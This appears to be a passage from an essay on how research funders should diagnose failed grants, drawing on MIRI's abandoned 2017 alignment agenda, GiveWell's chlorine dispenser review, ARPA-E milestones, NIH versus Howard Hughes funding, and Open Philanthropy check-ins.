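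A real audit that is right four times in five, whatever the true answer, is worth only about 0.75 when the rerun costs 20. A perfect test of the theory itself, if anyone could devise one, would be worth about 10.7, nearly four times as much as a perfect audit. A funder who can afford only one of the two should therefore find out what a test of the theory would cost before commissioning a long review of the records. The audit is faster, since reading logs and payrolls takes weeks and an experiment may take a year.

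### Who makes the diagnosis

Grantees gain from blaming implementation, because it keeps the idea credible and suggests that they need more money. Critics gain from blaming the theory, especially if they warned against it. Funders may not be neutral either, since a funder who paid late or withheld resources may have caused the implementation failure. OpenAI was both the funder and the employer of its Superalignment team, so it had a stake in how the team's closure was explained. The officer who recommended a grant also has a reputation to protect, and can avoid blaming anyone by saying the grant was always a long shot.

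A biased diagnosis can be worse than a noisy one. A team that blamed bad implementation for every failure would be right 59 percent of the time in the worked example, but the funder would learn nothing from its reports because they would be the same whatever the cause.

In 2022 GiveWell granted around $65 million to Evidence Action's program of chlorine dispensers, which let households treat their drinking water. According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, a separate study in Kenya then suggested that far fewer people were using chlorine than Evidence Action's own routine monitoring indicated. The two organisations commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, and GiveWell concluded that only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as it had estimated. It did not renew the grant, though it still supports dispensers in places where it expects them to be highly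 cost-effective.

GiveWell attributes the gap to several causes and doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. People may tell staff from the program that installed the dispenser what they think the staff want to hear. Without the outside surveys, a funder who saw disappointing health results might have concluded that chlorine doesn't protect children, when many households weren't using it.

It is safest for someone with no stake in the idea to read the records and write the verdict. The grantee, a critic and the funder can each submit a page naming the defect they think was decisive and the document that proves it. Admissions against a party's own interest deserve extra weight, such as a team's doubts about its theory or a funder's concession that the money came late.

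### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, began several new lines of alignment research in 2017. The most ambitious sought an alternative to gradient descent, which trains current AI models through many small adjustments. MIRI hoped to find a method that would produce AI systems people could understand and direct from the outset. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in its *2018 Update* (2018) that nobody there expected the research to end soon.

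The update also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Soares feared that insights about alignment might help people build more powerful AI. He also reported that researchers thought more freely in private, and he didn't want to spend time explaining half-formed ideas. He acknowledged that prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support, and he expected MIRI to bear the full consequences.

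Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether the cause was poor implementation by MIRI, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the theory.

An outsider can check only the start of the causal chain. MIRI aimed to hire around ten research staff in two years and hired eight. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above the range it had forecast, partly because it moved staff during the pandemic. So MIRI got most of the staff and money it had planned for. The public record doesn't identify a central experiment or its result.

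The intermediate variable is also hard to observe. MIRI was seeking what Soares called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He acknowledged that, for now, people would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

Soares listed the difficulty of the domain as a separate possible cause. It corresponds to the 0.80 in the worked example, the chance that a right theory succeeds when the team does everything well. If that chance was only 0.10 for MIRI's project, even a flawlessly run failure would lower a theory's probability only from 0.40 to 0.39. Nobody outside MIRI can say whether 0.10 is too low, or therefore how far the failure counts against the theory, so critics who think the theory was wrong and supporters who think it needed better engineers are both guessing.

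Soares presumably had access to everything and still couldn't decide among his three explanations. Perhaps the project never reached an experiment for which they predicted different results. If so, publishing all the notes wouldn't have settled the question, but it would have let others look for such an experiment.

MIRI's reasons for secrecy are mostly reasons against publication. They are much weaker reasons against letting one trusted reviewer read the records in confidence, or against depositing a dated file that stays sealed for some years. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, and a donor giving that much can make a confidential review a condition of the grant.

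### Deadlines

MIRI changed course without waiting for a diagnosis of what had gone wrong with its 2017 work. Soares argued that alignment researchers work under a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). He thought it better to give up on a project that was moving too slowly to affect the first such systems and look for one that might. Some staff left, others began new experiments, and a few kept trying to rescue the 2017 work. MIRI accepted that a rescue might succeed but pointed out that it would take time away from finding better plans.

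The argument that time is short can be sound even if the theory is right. Suppose a repaired rerun has a 0.32 chance of success but only an even chance of finishing in time. If a timely success is worth 100 and a late one nothing, the rerun returns 16 on average and costs 20. But the conclusion depends heavily on the deadline, and people tired of a project can always say that time is short. They should write down the date they have in mind, which MIRI's 2020 account doesn't do, so that others can later judge whether it was reasonable.

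A short deadline also makes slow, careful diagnosis less attractive. The funder may want to run the repaired program at the same time as the test that distinguishes theory failure from implementation failure, although some of that work will be wasted. Or the funder can move to problems where results arrive sooner, which ARIA gave as one reason for turning from power grids to software.

### Cheaper reruns

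AI agents like Anthropic's automated researchers may change the decision by making a second attempt cheaper. In the worked example, cutting the cost of a rerun from 20 to 10 makes the audit worthless, because the rerun is then worth its cost even after a well-implemented failure, when the chance of success is 0.13. A funder could then skip the dispute about who was at fault and run the experiment again. Agents would also check the idea without having a career invested in it, though agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

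Cheap reruns also make lucky results more likely, because teams can run more of them. A useless method with a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The funder should fix the number of attempts in advance and confirm any success on fresh data, so that a lucky rerun doesn't rescue a wrong theory.

Agents can repeat only what somebody wrote down. They would need MIRI's code and notes to replicate its work, and a debate experiment with human judges would still need people to judge it. The savings will probably be largest where code, data and an automatic score already exist, but diagnosis was already easiest in those cases.

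### Stopping rules set in advance

Funders should decide what would end a grant before it starts, when nobody knows whom the rule will hurt. For a research agenda, the rule might read: "Funding ends after eighteen months if the team hasn't run the central experiment, or has run it to the agreed standard and the method failed. An outside reviewer may allow one extension for a specified repair. The team will receive six months' pay to close the project down." The closing payment matters because a team facing sudden unemployment has a strong reason to hide bad news.

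ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds risky energy technology, uses a looser version. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), program directors meet each team at least quarterly and rate the project green, yellow or red. Red means the project has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover. Of 440 completed projects, 25 had ended early, and all but three of those were rated red at the end.

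ARPA-E has no fixed rule for ending projects, such as stopping any project after two red quarters. Its ratings suggest a reason, since a project rated red had a 34 percent chance of a better rating in the next quarter. The National Academies give the hypothetical example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months, which a rigid rule would treat as failure. Some projects had several red quarters in a row and still ran to full term.

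Discretion leaves a poorer record. At least 45 percent of the projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the agency didn't systematically record why. A team may drop a milestone because the data showed it was pointless or because the team couldn't reach it. Someone diagnosing the project afterwards would need to know which, and one sentence written at the time would be enough to explain it.

Goldstein and Kearney (*Know when to fold 'em*, 2020) used ARPA-E's internal data and found that staff changed budgets and timelines more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had cut went on to produce fewer short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size. Staff may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts may have caused the shortfall. To find out which, ARPA-E would have to leave a random selection of struggling projects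 alone.

Without a scheduled review, people may not consider stopping. David Dalrymple told ARIA that he hadn't thought of dropping its machine-learning competition at such a late stage until a colleague suggested it.

### What stopping rules cost in exploratory research

Stopping rules can do harm where most programs are expected to fail. If a correct idea has a 30 percent chance of producing its result within the grant, a rule that ends every program without a success will end 70 percent of the programs with correct ideas. The decision to stop should therefore depend on what the team did and learned. A team that ran a sound experiment and got an ambiguous result has done better than one that avoided the experiment, although neither has succeeded.

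Strict reviews may also make researchers timid. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) describe how Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. It worked within four years, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

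The paper compares NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder. Hughes appointed scientists for five years, usually renewed them at least once, let them change direction, and gave anyone it dropped two more years of funding. A typical NIH grant lasted three years and paid for a specified project. The Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers than similar prize-winning NIH grantees, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also had 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before their appointment.

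One would expect more hits and more flops if people were taking larger risks. But Hughes chose its investigators rather than assigning them at random, so it may have spotted talent that the comparison did not account for. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite.

In the economic model behind the study, a funder gets bolder work by promising not to stop early, even if it would later prefer to stop. That promise conflicts with a go/no-go review. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) suggests that agencies like ARPA-E avoid this conflict by leaving the exploration to program directors, who choose risky projects and tolerate failures across the set while staying strict with each one. The paper adds that this works only where a mission has measurable sub-goals, which much basic research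 lacks. An alignment agenda with a test of whether its methods detect planted lies would qualify, but MIRI's search for deconfusion probably wouldn't.

### Funders that look back at their grants

Davis (2018) explains in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that Open Philanthropy dropped its plan to evaluate every grant in depth because a funder learns little from any one grant if most of them fail. The organisation accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, and Davis wrote that many of its grants would fail even though the thinking and execution were sound. Instead of in-depth evaluations, staff called grantees about every six months and, when a grant came up for renewal, scored the predictions they had made at the start.

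This is reasonable for a single grant, but it could also excuse years of bad judgment. A funder can guard against that by checking its predictions across many grants. If every grant has a 10 percent chance of success, 20 independent grants will all fail about 12 percent of the time, and 30 will all fail about 4 percent of the time. A funder with 30 failures and no successes should suspect that its 10 percent estimate was too high, even if each failure had a good excuse.

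Davis also reports a decision to stop that may have been a mistake. Open Philanthropy had funded a program to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The program placed 58 in 2016, against a goal of 150, and Open Philanthropy declined to renew the grant, largely because American farmers showed less interest than expected and the visa process was slow. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms obtained visas for 59 Haitians. The program may only have needed more time, or it may already have done its job, in which case more money would have added nothing.

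GiveWell does more than most funders to compare results with expectations. *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes GiveWell's reviews, which typically take place two or three years after a grant. One found that a $17 million grant for cash incentives to vaccinate children in northern Nigeria had been about twice as cost-effective as predicted, because the program reached roughly twice as many children at about half the cost per child. Reviewing successes as well as failures is useful, since a funder who examines only disappointments will never learn that it stops too early.

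In another case, GiveWell had paid for advice to Tanzania's government on treating childhood pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48 to 90 percent, but the government had already been working towards that, so it is hard to say how much the advice contributed.

GiveWell was reviewing its own decisions, with the usual temptation to judge them favorably, and it found an error in the Nigerian estimate twelve days after publishing it. A speaker in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026) said that, as far as they knew, systematic comparisons of this kind are "extremely rare" among funders. Funders with less staff can at least copy how GiveWell checked 198 of its forecasts about grants. It grouped them by the probability its staff had given and counted how many in each group came true. This takes only a spreadsheet, provided that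 somebody wrote down the probabilities before the results came in.
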